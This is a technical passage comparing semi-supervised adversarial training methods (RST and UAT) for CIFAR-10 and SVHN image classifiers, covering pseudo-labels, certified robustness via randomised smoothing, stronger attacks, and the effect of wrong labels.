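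The extra pictures also protect the student from overfitting. In the run with unlabelled pictures, robust accuracy did not decline. With the same settings but only the 50,000 labelled pictures, it fell towards the end of training while natural accuracy kept rising, and it finished at only about 50%. Using Zhang and colleagues' settings and keeping the weights with the best validation score raised this to 54.1%.

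Carmon and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit from the labelled pictures alone by randomly altering them. Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, added about 4 points to the overfitted network. AutoAugment, which applies a tuned mixture of edits, added nothing, though both methods clearly improve natural accuracy in ordinary training.

### Why the teacher faces no attacker

The teacher assigns pseudo-labels only to unaltered pictures. The attacker then perturbs each picture, and the student has to predict the same pseudo-label everywhere in the perturbation ball around the original picture. The teacher's prediction for the perturbed picture doesn't matter.

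A robust teacher would be worse, because adversarial training lowers natural accuracy. Carmon and colleagues' teacher is a Wide ResNet 28-10, like the student, and reaches 96.0% on the CIFAR-10 test set with ordinary training. The published TRADES network reaches 84.9%. Using it as the teacher would raise the first term of the bound with a teacher's labels from 4 points to 15.

The student mislabels 10.3% of unaltered test pictures, while its teacher mislabels 4.0%. In the linear regression of Raghunathan and colleagues, the student's natural error could never exceed the teacher's, but that guarantee does not apply to these networks.

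### Three versions of unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato and colleagues developed a similar family of methods called unsupervised adversarial training (UAT). UAT-FT uses fixed targets from a teacher. UAT-OT uses online targets, where the network's current prediction on the unaltered image is the target for the perturbed one. UAT++ uses both.

To compare the losses, let $p(x)$ be the student's list of class probabilities and $\bar p(x)$ the same list held constant during the update. $\text{CE}(t, p)$ is the cross-entropy of $p$ for label $t$, and $\text{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss on one unlabelled picture $x$ with pseudo-label $t$ is then:

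| Method | Loss on an unlabelled picture |
|---|---|
| RST | $\text{CE}(t, p(x)) + \beta \max_{x'} \text{KL}(p(x), p(x'))$ |
| UAT-FT | $\max_{x'} \text{CE}(t, p(x'))$ |
| UAT-OT | $\lambda \max_{x'} \text{KL}(\bar p(x), p(x'))$ |
| UAT++ | $\max_{x'} \text{CE}(t, p(x')) + \lambda \max_{x'} \text{KL}(\bar p(x), p(x'))$ |

UAT-FT follows the pseudocode above, with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial cross-entropy as $L_{\text{robust}}$ instead of the TRADES loss. Both groups describe the relation between their methods this way. In RST, the pseudo-label is applied only to the prediction on the unaltered image, and the second term of the TRADES loss then trains the student to make similar predictions throughout the ball. In UAT-FT, the student is trained to match the pseudo-label directly at the worst point in the ball.

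The choice of loss determines how heavily training penalises instability relative to disagreement with the teacher. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture has the pseudo-label "cat". If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered picture and 0.4 on the perturbed one, the loss is 0.92 under UAT-FT and 3.41 under RST with $\beta = 6$. If the student is instead stable but disagrees with the teacher, giving "cat" a probability of 0.1 on both pictures, the loss is 2.30 under either method. In this example, UAT-FT therefore penalises the disagreement more than the instability, and RST does the reverse.

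Uesato and colleagues set $\lambda = 5$, and their attack minimised the margin between the target label's score and the best competing score. In UAT++, they saved computation by reusing the first term's perturbation in the second. When the unlabelled pictures came from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, they filled each batch with labelled and unlabelled pictures in proportion to the sizes of the two sets. For pictures from Tiny Images, they scaled the losses so that the labelled and unlabelled parts of a batch had equal total weight, the same balance Carmon and colleagues chose.

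No experiment isolates the effect of the robust loss. Under the same 20-step attack, the two groups' best CIFAR-10 networks scored within about one point of each other. The networks also differed in size, batch size and how each group filtered Tiny Images, so Carmon and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which loss is better.

### Fixed or online targets

Online targets are simpler because they need no teacher. The evidence on how well they work is mixed.

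Carmon and colleagues tested online targets with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the same 500,000 unlabelled images as in RST. They used the full TRADES loss on the labelled images and only its KL term, which needs no labels, on the unlabelled ones. This is a form of virtual adversarial training with a stronger attack. The network reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for RST and 55.4% for the published TRADES network, which had no extra data but is somewhat larger than the other two. Carmon and colleagues' own reproduction of TRADES at the same size as their other networks reached 54.1%, so online targets gained 2.4 points and fixed pseudo-labels gained 8.4.

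They also tried to improve the online version by penalising uncertain predictions, a standard way in semi-supervised learning to stop predictions from collapsing to equal probabilities. On a smaller network, robust accuracy fell from 53.6% without the penalty to 43.4% with a moderate penalty and 15.4% with a strong one. Holding the prediction at $x$ constant and changing the weight of the unlabelled images made no noticeable difference.

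Uesato and colleagues got a much better result from online targets alone (UAT-OT), using few labels. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, UAT-OT gained 12.9 points of robust accuracy over the best method without unlabelled data. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images, it gained 16.9 points. The combined method, UAT++, gained about 22 points on CIFAR-10, so online targets alone achieved roughly 60% of its improvement. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, online targets alone achieved less than 30% of the improvement from RST.

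One likely reason is that the networks started from very different levels. With 4,000 labels, supervised adversarial training reached only 32.5% robust accuracy, so almost any training that encouraged stability on new pictures helped. With 50,000 labels, the network had already learned some of this stability from the labelled pictures. The ratio of unlabelled to labelled pictures can't explain the difference, since it was eight to one in the first case and ten to one in the second.

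The online term also acts as a strong regulariser. Uesato and colleagues found that UAT-FT reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, while UAT-OT and UAT++ stayed below 80% on the same schedule. This regularisation should be most useful when there are few training images. In RST, the 500,000 extra images already prevented the late decline in robust accuracy.

Carmon and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of fixed targets. First, their teacher was accurate enough for its labels to give the student a direct and mostly correct signal. Second, a network in adversarial training never becomes very accurate on unaltered pictures, so its own predictions make poor targets. Their online network, which learned from its own labels, had 83.2% natural accuracy, compared with 96.0% for the teacher. With 4,000 labels the teacher is also less accurate, so fixing its labels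 should help less.

Results on SVHN give some support to the second explanation. Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy less on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, at least at the smaller radius of 4/255. Carmon and colleagues measured 94.7% after adversarial training, compared with 96.6% for the ordinary teacher. The adversarially trained network's own predictions are therefore almost as good as the teacher's, which would explain why Uesato and colleagues saw a clear advantage for fixed targets on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN.

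The two experiments also differed in the source of the unlabelled images, the loss on the labelled ones and the attack used in training. Neither group varied the number of labels for online targets alone, so the contribution of each factor is unknown. Uesato and colleagues found that UAT++ outperformed both of its components, which suggests that fixed labels and online smoothing provide partly different information.

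### Certificates from random noise

The results so far measure robustness against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. Carmon and colleagues also built a version of RST whose robustness can be proved. It replaces the search for the worst perturbation with random noise, an approach called stability training:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(x, t) = \text{CE}(t, p(x)) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N(x, \sigma^2 I)}\, \text{KL}(p(x), p(x')).$$

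The noise has $\sigma = 0.25$, so it typically changes each brightness value by about 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, far more than the 8 the attacker is allowed. Training needs no PGD, and each update took less than a fifth of the processor time that the adversarial version needed.

The noise returns at test time. Randomised smoothing turns the trained network $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that outputs the label $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the picture:

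$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[f(x + \delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the output of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof of this result. Moving the picture a distance $r$ changes $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's probability by at most $r/\sigma$. In the worst case, the value for the leading label falls at this rate while the value for the runner-up rises at the same rate, and the two meet at $r = R$. With $\sigma = 0.25$,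 the radius is 0.32 if 90% of noisy copies get one label and 10% get another, and 0.58 if the split is 99% to 1%.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Carmon and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They classified 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, with a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. If all 10,000 copies get the same label, the limit is 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80, the largest this procedure can certify. Certification took 19 hours on two graphics processors.

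*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that a certificate of this kind proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Like the smoothness term, it can therefore be computed without a label. Certified accuracy does require labels, because it is the share of test pictures that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at the chosen radius.

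#### From Euclidean distance to the usual radius

The proof covers perturbations of limited Euclidean length, whereas the attacker in most of the experiments may change every brightness value by up to $\epsilon$. With $d$ values, the length of such a perturbation is at most $\epsilon\sqrt d$. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a certificate at Euclidean radius 0.435 covers every change of up to 2/255 per value. Covering the usual 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, more than twice the largest possible with Carmon and colleagues' settings. Their certified results therefore apply to a much weaker attacker than their PGD results do.

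At a radius of 2/255, RST with 500,000 unlabelled pictures reached 63.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.6% for stability training on the labelled pictures alone. Natural accuracy also rose, from 77.9% to 80.7%. Certified accuracy varied by about half a point in either direction across three repeated runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. At other Euclidean radii, the gain was 3 to 5 points. Online targets again improved certified accuracy much less than fixed pseudo-labels did.

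The SVHN experiment shows how much of this gain depends on correct labels. Carmon and colleagues trained with the 73,000 core pictures alone, then added the 531,000 extra pictures with pseudo-labels, and finally added them with their true labels. The columns give certified accuracy at four Euclidean radii, with the change per brightness value that each one covers:

| Training data | 0 | 0.22 (1/255) | 0.435 (2/255) | 0.555 (0.01) |
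|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 90.1% | 80.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| 73,000 labelled, 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 93.2% | 84.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| 604,000 labelled | 93.6% | 84.9% | 70.0% | 59.8% |

Using true labels instead of pseudo-labels adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so pseudo-labels provide about nine tenths of the improvement. But the teacher was unusually accurate and mislabelled only 1.6% of the extra pictures, which are easier to classify than the test set.

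### Certified training with more data

Salman and colleagues later improved the training of the underlying network by attacking the smoothed classifier. They averaged the network's probabilities over several noisy copies of the input to find the direction of the attack, then trained the network on noisy copies of the resulting adversarial example. Attacking the unsmoothed network, as in standard adversarial training, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

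They repeated the training with Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled pictures and pseudo-labels, and separately with a network that they had first trained on ImageNet. For each radius, the table gives the certified accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model in each group:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 13% |
| Salman and colleagues, labelled pictures only | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 29% |
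| With pseudo-labelled pictures | 80% | 63% | 52% | 40% | 29% |
| With ImageNet pre-training | 80% | 62% | 52% | 38% | 30% |

Pseudo-labelled pictures add 7 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but nothing at 1.5. Certifying a large radius requires strong noise, and the information left in a noisy picture may then limit accuracy more than the number of training pictures does. Pre-training on labelled ImageNet pictures gave almost the same gains as the pseudo-labels, and combining the two added little. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues' best model had a certified accuracy of 68.2%, 4.4 points above the result of Carmon and colleagues.

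A smoothed classifier can also use extra data without robust training. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) denoises each noisy copy of the input with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. It then passes the result to an ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10, that classifier was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled dataset. The method set new records for certified accuracy against Euclidean-norm perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

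Other networks give certificates that are not subject to sampling error. Brau and colleagues describe networks whose layers limit how far the output can move for a given change in the input. If the scores can change by at most $L$ times the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the prediction is stable up to a radius equal to the gap between the two highest scores divided by $L\sqrt2$. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network instead of thousands.

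Extra pictures also help deterministic certificates. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added generated pictures to the training of four kinds of certified network and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.28 points. The best results were 69.05% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 41.78% at the usual limit of 8/255 per brightness value. The 41.78% is about 25 points below the best leaderboard result against AutoAttack in 2021. That difference may come partly from attacks that AutoAttack misses and partly from the restrictions that make a network's robustness provable. The gains were largest for networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy, and the generated pictures mostly closed that gap.

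The generator in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) produces each picture from a class name, which becomes the picture's label. A non-robust classifier with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 then scores how well each picture fits its label, and the lowest-scoring 20% are discarded. Like the teacher in RST, this classifier is highly accurate on unaltered pictures, but it checks labels instead of supplying them.

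## How much of the value of labelled data unlabelled data recover

Giving the SVHN network true labels instead of pseudo-labels raised its certified accuracy by less than half a point. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues made the same comparison for adversarial training, and it is the most direct measure of what labels are worth. The experimenter takes a fully labelled dataset, hides part of the labels and trains a network on the whole set, with pseudo-labels where the true ones are missing. A second network gets all the true labels back, and a third sees only the pictures that kept theirs. Write $A_{\text{pseudo}}$, $A_{\text{true}}$ and $A_{\text{few}}$ for the robust accuracies of these three networks. The share of the labelled pictures' value that the unlabelled ones recover is then

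$$\frac{A_{\text{pseudo}} - A_{\text{few}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{few}}}.$$

### Hiding labels and restoring them

Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of the 73,000 core SVHN images and hid those of the 531,000 extra ones. They let the attacker change each brightness value by up to 4/255, half the usual radius, because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results. Uesato and colleagues kept far fewer labels, 4,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on SVHN, and tested the trained networks with a 20-step gradient attack. The attack radius was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.6/255) on SVHN.

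| Dataset | Labelled | Unlabelled | $A_{\text{few}}$ | $A_{\text{pseudo}}$ | $A_{\text{true}}$ | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, RST | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, UAT++ | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% | 94% |
| SVHN, UAT++ | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 91% |

The last column, computed from the other accuracies, differs from the claim by Uesato and colleagues that UAT++ captures "over 97.6% / 97.9%" of the improvement on the two datasets. Their figures match $A_{\text{pseudo}}/A_{\text{true}}$, the ratio of the two accuracies, which is about 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on SVHN. This ratio includes the accuracy achieved with the labelled pictures alone. By the same measure, the CIFAR-10 network that never saw an unlabelled picture would already "capture" 59% of the improvement, and the SVHN network 77%. The paper's abstract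 gives a lower figure, "over 95%", which is still slightly too high. The main finding holds, since the unlabelled data still recover more than nine tenths of the improvement, but hiding the labels removes 6% to 9% of it, where the paper's figures imply a little over 2%.

The shares are also less precise than they look, because each CIFAR-10 accuracy has a standard error of about half a point and the accuracies with pseudo-labels and true labels differ by only 1.4 points.

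#### Why the SVHN test is an easy one

The 96% from Carmon and colleagues is the highest of the three figures, and it comes from the least demanding test. Their teacher mislabelled 1.6% of the extra pictures, or about 8,500. The network with pseudo-labels and the network with true labels trained on the same 604,000 pictures, and 98.6% of the labels matched, so a large difference in robust accuracy would have been surprising. The measured difference of 0.4 points is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

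The CIFAR-10 test is harder on the method, because a teacher with 4,000 labels makes many more mistakes. In a separate experiment, Uesato and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on different numbers of CIFAR-10 labels, and the error rate was 7% with 20,000 labels and 48% with 500. The teacher with 4,000 labels should lie somewhere in between, and UAT++ still recovered 94%. (UAT++ also has a loss term that ignores the pseudo-labels, so the result isn't a pure test of them.)

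In Carmon and colleagues' SVHN test, the network trained on only the core set reached 75.3% robust accuracy, which may be too low a baseline. Every network received 98,000 updates with batches of 128 images, so this one went through its images about 170 times and the others about 21 times. On CIFAR-10, long training on a small set reduced robust accuracy. If the same happened on SVHN, the 10.7-point gain from the extra images is an overestimate. But the recovered share would hardly change; with a baseline of 80%, it would be 94%.

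#### Comparison with ordinary training

Carmon and colleagues also trained SVHN networks in the ordinary way on the same three sets. Natural accuracy was 96.6% with the core set alone, 97.1% with pseudo-labelled extras and 98.2% with true labels for the extras. The pseudo-labels, which came from the same teacher and included the same 8,500 wrong labels, recovered only about a third of the improvement from true labels.

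An ordinary student mostly learns to reproduce its teacher's answers, so it gains little from pseudo-labels beyond what the teacher has already learned. The network adversarially trained on only the core set classifies 94.7% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify about a fifth of those. More pictures reduce this vulnerability even if some of their labels are wrong. The contrast supports both groups' original argument that robustness is a favourable case for self-training.

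#### Euclidean perturbations

Uesato and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test in short runs with an attacker whose changes to each image were limited in Euclidean length. At a radius of 0.435, accuracy was 47.3% with few labels, 66.3% with UAT and 70.3% with all the labels. UAT thus recovered 83% of the gap between few and all labels, the lowest share in either paper.

At twice that radius, 0.87, the paper gives 32.7% for few labels, 55.2% for UAT and 53.9% for all labels, which would put UAT ahead of full supervision. But the paper's text says that UAT almost matches full supervision, with a gain of 21 points and over 90% of the improvement. That description fits only if the last two numbers were swapped, in which case UAT's share of the improvement is 94%.

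Pseudo-labels may therefore recover less of the value of labelled data against a weaker attacker. That would make sense, because natural risk is then a larger part of adversarial risk, and results from ordinary training show that pseudo-labels help least with natural risk. However, the evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only two short runs.

### Adding pictures that never had labels

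Hiding labels in a fully labelled dataset gives a clean comparison, but in practice one would keep every label and add unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues did this with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 images from Tiny Images. Their network reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network, and 89.7% natural accuracy, compared with 84.9%. The gain in robust accuracy persisted at attack radii from about 2/255 to 10/255 when they tuned the attack separately for each radius.

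Nobody has labelled the 500,000 pictures, so this test has no $A_{\text{true}}$ and the recovered share is unknown. The test shows only that the pictures are useful.

#### The right baseline

The published TRADES network is a Wide ResNet 34-10, with 34 layers, while the RST student has 28 layers of the same width. The 28-layer TRADES networks that Carmon and colleagues trained themselves are a closer match, and the choice of when to stop matters a great deal:

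| Training, 28 layers | Robust | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled only, RST settings, last weights | 50.8% | 85.8% |
| Labelled only, TRADES settings, best weights | 54.1% | 84.5% |
| With 500,000 unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 89.7% |

Without the extra pictures, robust accuracy falls late in training, which is now usually called robust overfitting. Early stopping, which keeps the weights from before the fall, avoids most of the damage without extra training. The unlabelled pictures seem to add 11.7 points of robust accuracy over the first row, but 8.4 points over the second, which is the fairer baseline. Better settings and early stopping could therefore have provided about 3 of the 11.7 points.

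Natural accuracy gives no warning of the problem, so someone who watched only the ordinary validation score would train for too long.

Other groups' results suggest that the early-stopped baseline is not unusually weak. Croce and colleagues' public leaderboard lists robust accuracy of 53.42% for the network from *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020) and 53.08% for the TRADES network, which is half as wide. Both are Wide ResNets trained without extra images.

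#### Data augmentation as a substitute

Altered copies of the labelled pictures are easier to obtain than new pictures, and they work better in ordinary training. With the same 28-layer network, Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled pictures raised natural accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%, whereas AutoAugment, which makes such copies, takes it to 97.4%.

In adversarial training, by contrast, unlabelled data helps more than augmentation. In the augmentation experiment, Cutout raised robust accuracy only from 47.5% to 51.2%, and AutoAugment gave 47.4%. Both results are below the 54.1% achieved by early stopping alone, and more than 11 points below RST.

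However, these networks all trained to the end, and the training curves show that AutoAugment did not prevent overfitting and Cutout only reduced it. Carmon and colleagues did not combine either method with early stopping, so the experiment doesn't establish how much augmentation adds to a well-chosen baseline. It does show that the two standard recipes cannot simply replace new images.

#### Labelled pictures from another source

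Another option is to use labelled data from a different dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a network on labelled ImageNet images, then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 54.92%, compared with 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' network, which has the same 28-layer design. Half a million unlabelled images similar to those in CIFAR-10 therefore helped more than a larger labelled dataset of mostly dissimilar images, although Carmon and colleagues caution that the comparison is rough because the training methods also differ.

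### Stronger attacks and duplicate pictures

All the accuracies so far depend on the attack used to measure them, and a gain is real only if it persists under a stronger attack. The two groups' results differ in how well they hold up under stronger attacks.

Carmon and colleagues tuned PGD to do as much damage as possible to their own RST network, which should make the comparison with TRADES conservative. Their final version takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. Going from five to twenty starting points lowered robust accuracy by only another 0.2 points. AutoAttack later found about 3 points more, but it found nearly as many for TRADES:

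| Attack | TRADES | RST | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 56.6% | 63.1% | 6.5 |
| Tuned PGD | 55.4% | 62.5% | 7.1 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 59.53% | 6.45 |

The gain is roughly 6.5 to 7 points under all three attacks.

Uesato and colleagues tested their networks with MultiTargeted, an attack that takes much more computation than an ordinary one. An ordinary attack searches for any change to the picture that makes the classifier wrong. MultiTargeted runs a separate search for each wrong class, looking for a change that makes the classifier choose that class, and keeps the most damaging result. With nine wrong classes, 20 random starts and 200 steps per start, this can take 36,000 gradient steps per picture instead of 20.

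Their main comparison uses 200,000 pictures from Tiny Images and the same Wide ResNet design as TRADES. Numbers after the name are layers:

| Network | Natural | 20 steps | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++, 34 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 70 | 86.75% | 62.89% | 55.04% |
| UAT++, 106 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

At the same depth, switching from the twenty-step attack to MultiTargeted cuts the advantage of UAT++ over TRADES from 5.07 points to 0.77, which is small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy falls by 4.5 points for TRADES and 8.8 for UAT++, so the twenty-step attack had overestimated the robustness of UAT++ much more. Uesato and colleagues looked for gradient masking, where a network's loss surface misleads attacks that follow gradients. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD, which is evidence against masking. But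 among the images that only MultiTargeted could break, they found some on which PGD ended at quite different losses from different starting points, a sign that it was getting stuck.

The paper's headline improvement of about 4 points over TRADES comes from the 106-layer network. Of its 3.72 points under MultiTargeted, 2.95 come from deepening the network from 34 to 106 layers on the same images. The table has no 106-layer network trained without extra images, so we can't tell how much of those 2.95 points a deeper network would have gained without them. Croce and colleagues list a 70-layer network of twice the width that reached 57.14% in 2020 without extra data, so size and better training can achieve a good deal by themselves.

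The figure of 0.77 points may understate the value of the unlabelled images. Uesato and colleagues found that networks trained on the larger sets had low robust accuracy even on their training images. A network that can't fit its training set gains little from more data, so it may need extra depth to benefit. The comparison with TRADES also changes both the loss and the data. Separating these effects would require training a UAT++ network without unlabelled images at each depth.

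The same correction could affect the hidden-label tests, since Uesato and colleagues ran them with only the twenty-step attack. A stronger attack would lower all three accuracies, but not necessarily equally. The model collection of Croce and colleagues doesn't include UAT++ either, so MultiTargeted remains the strictest test that UAT++'s developers report.

Duplicates can also inflate a score. CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, so a careless search there for extra pictures can return near-copies of the test set. The first version of Uesato and colleagues' paper removed only exact duplicates. When they later removed near-duplicates too, about a million pictures in all, robust accuracies dropped by roughly 0.5 to 2 points across their experiments, which is as large as the same-depth gain under MultiTargeted. The figures above are the corrected ones. Carmon and colleagues were stricter and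 discarded every picture within a fixed distance of any test picture, which left 66 million of the original 79 million as candidates.

### Which part of the risk falls

Uesato and colleagues explain their results by saying that unlabelled pictures mainly improve the smoothness term on new data, and do less for the classification term. The published accuracies allow a partial check, because adversarial risk is exactly natural risk plus boundary risk. Subtracting natural risk from adversarial risk for each network, and then comparing the networks, gives the change in each term in percentage points:

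| Comparison | Attack | Adversarial risk | Natural risk | Boundary risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: published TRADES to RST | Tuned PGD | −7.1 | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| CIFAR-10: 28-layer TRADES to RST | Tuned PGD | −8.4 | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| CIFAR-10: published TRADES to RST | AutoAttack | −6.45 | −4.77 | −1.68 |
| CIFAR-10: TRADES to UAT++, 34 layers | 20 steps | −5.07 | −0.93 | −4.14 |
| CIFAR-10: TRADES to UAT++, 34 layers | MultiTargeted | −0.77 | −0.93 | +0.16 |
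| SVHN: core set to RST | Tuned PGD | −10.7 | −2.4 | −8.3 |

For RST on CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the improvement comes from natural risk, the classification term. The larger pair of networks on the leaderboard has the same split. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained a Wide ResNet 70-16 with and without extra images. Croce and colleagues list natural and robust accuracies of 91.10% and 65.87% with the extra images, and 85.29% and 57.14% without them. Adversarial risk is 8.73 points lower with the extra images, and natural risk accounts for 5.81 of those points.

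UAT++ seems to fit the smoothness explanation under the weak attack, where a reduction in boundary risk accounts for four fifths of the gain. That reduction disappears under the MultiTargeted attack.

On SVHN, the two terms shrank by almost the same proportion, natural risk by 45% and boundary risk by 43%. Boundary risk accounted for more than three quarters of the gain because the core-set network's natural risk was only 5.3% and had little room to fall. On CIFAR-10, natural risk fell by 32% and boundary risk by only 8%.

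Taken literally, the claim that unlabelled data mainly affect boundary risk is therefore wrong for CIFAR-10. There are three reasons to be careful about drawing a stronger conclusion.

The first is $\beta$, the weight of the stability penalty in TRADES, which controls the trade-off between natural and boundary risk. Carmon and colleagues left it at 6, the value Zhang and colleagues had used without extra data. A higher $\beta$ could probably have turned part of RST's gain in natural accuracy into lower boundary risk. The split in the table therefore depends on the choice of $\beta$ as well as the data. It would be better to train both kinds of network at many values of $\beta$ and compare their boundary risks at equal natural risk.

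Pictures can also move from natural risk to boundary risk. This happens when a network starts to classify a picture correctly but an attacker can still change the answer. The fall in boundary risk is net of these additions. An alternative measure is the share of correctly classified pictures that an attacker can flip. This share drops from 35% for TRADES to 30% for RST on CIFAR-10, and from 20% to 11% on SVHN.

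Finally, the smoothness term differs from boundary risk because it also counts unstable pictures that the network gets wrong. The published accuracies only show that the term lies between boundary risk and adversarial risk, which is between 29.5% and 44.6% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 and between 27.2% and 37.5% for RST. From TRADES to RST, the term may have fallen by much more than boundary risk did, or even have risen.

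The unlabelled pictures reduced the loss of natural accuracy that adversarial training causes. On unaltered pictures, the 28-layer TRADES network is 11.5 points less accurate than the ordinary teacher, while the RST student is 6.3 points less accurate. This improvement doesn't mean that the pseudo-labels taught the student what the classes look like, because the teacher learned from the same 50,000 labels as TRADES, and the same unlabelled pictures improved ordinary training by only 0.4 points. The result agrees with the argument of Raghunathan and colleagues that part of the loss comes from having too few inputs. The smoothness explanation could therefore be right that more pictures make it easier to learn stable predictions, even though much of the benefit appears as natural accuracy.

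On SVHN, the network trained with pseudo-labels has a natural risk of 2.9%, compared with 2.5% for the one trained with true labels. Boundary risk is 11.1% for both. The 0.4-point increase from wrong labels is therefore entirely in the classification term, as the smoothness argument predicts, although three runs are too few to confirm a difference this small.

### Labels used outside the loss

The 4,000 labels in Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test are only those used in the training loss. The researchers also set aside 10,000 labelled images from each training set as validation data to tune the learning-rate schedule. They therefore used 14,000 labels in total on CIFAR-10 and 11,000 on SVHN, where only 1,000 were used in the training loss.

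Choosing between a few schedules uses much less of the information in the labels than training on them does, so it probably didn't raise the accuracies much. A smaller validation set of 1,000 pictures might have led to the same choice, since the standard error at 50% accuracy would be 1.6 points, small enough to reject a bad schedule. But somebody with only 4,000 labels in total would have to take the validation pictures out of those 4,000, and *Are Labels Required* doesn't measure how much accuracy that would lose. The validation set affects the recovered shares less than the label count, because the network with all the labels could use the same set.

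The pictures from Tiny Images depend on labels in another way, because both groups used a trained classifier to select them:

- Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. It learned from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a million random pictures from Tiny Images. For each of the ten classes, they kept the 50,000 pictures that it assigned to the class most confidently.
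- Uesato and colleagues started from the search words that had originally found each picture, and kept those that matched a class name or a narrower term, such as a breed of dog. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 then ranked the pictures in each class. The search word is itself a weak label, though no one had to check it.

When the student trains on all 50,000 labels, selecting the pictures requires no additional ones, so the headline result of Carmon and colleagues uses only 50,000 labels. The problem arises when an experiment gives the student fewer labels but keeps pictures chosen by a classifier trained on all 50,000. Carmon and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own runs with fewer labels, but argue that a slightly worse selection would change little because RST tolerates some irrelevant pictures.

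Their selection step also partly used the test set. The classifier's ability to tell CIFAR-10 from the rest of Tiny Images began to decline late in training, so they used an earlier version, chosen partly by its performance on CIFAR-10 test images. This used no class labels, only the fact that the images came from CIFAR-10, but it could have tilted the selection slightly towards images that resemble the test set.

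Even the hidden-label tests use curated data. As Uesato and colleagues point out, people built CIFAR-10 by choosing pictures that belonged to one of ten classes, rejecting line drawings and making sure that only one object of the class was visible. Hiding the labels doesn't undo this selection, so the recovered shares of 91% to 96% measure the effect of omitting only the last step, writing down each picture's class.

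## What wrong pseudo-labels do to robustness

In the hidden-label tests, the teachers' error rates depended on the available labels. An experimenter has to vary the error rate deliberately to find out how many wrong pseudo-labels a student can tolerate.

### Raising the error rate on purpose

Uesato and colleagues divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into two halves. They trained teachers on one half and a UAT-FT student on the other, with true labels for 4,000 of its pictures and pseudo-labels for the remaining 16,000. They produced wrong pseudo-labels in two ways:

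- For random errors, they changed a chosen share of the labels to a wrong class picked at random.
- For teacher errors, they trained the teacher on fewer pictures. With 20,000 pictures it mislabelled 7%, and with 500 it mislabelled 48%.

With random errors, the student's robust accuracy was almost level between 1% and 20% wrong labels and fell by less than 10 points when half were wrong. At the highest noise level, the student was still 8.0 points above the best method without unlabelled pictures. With teacher errors, robust accuracy was almost level between 7% and 23%, and at 48% the student's lead was 6.3 points. (In their summary of the experiment, Uesato and colleagues quote the 8.0 points for a teacher with nearly 50% error, but that margin belongs to the random errors.)

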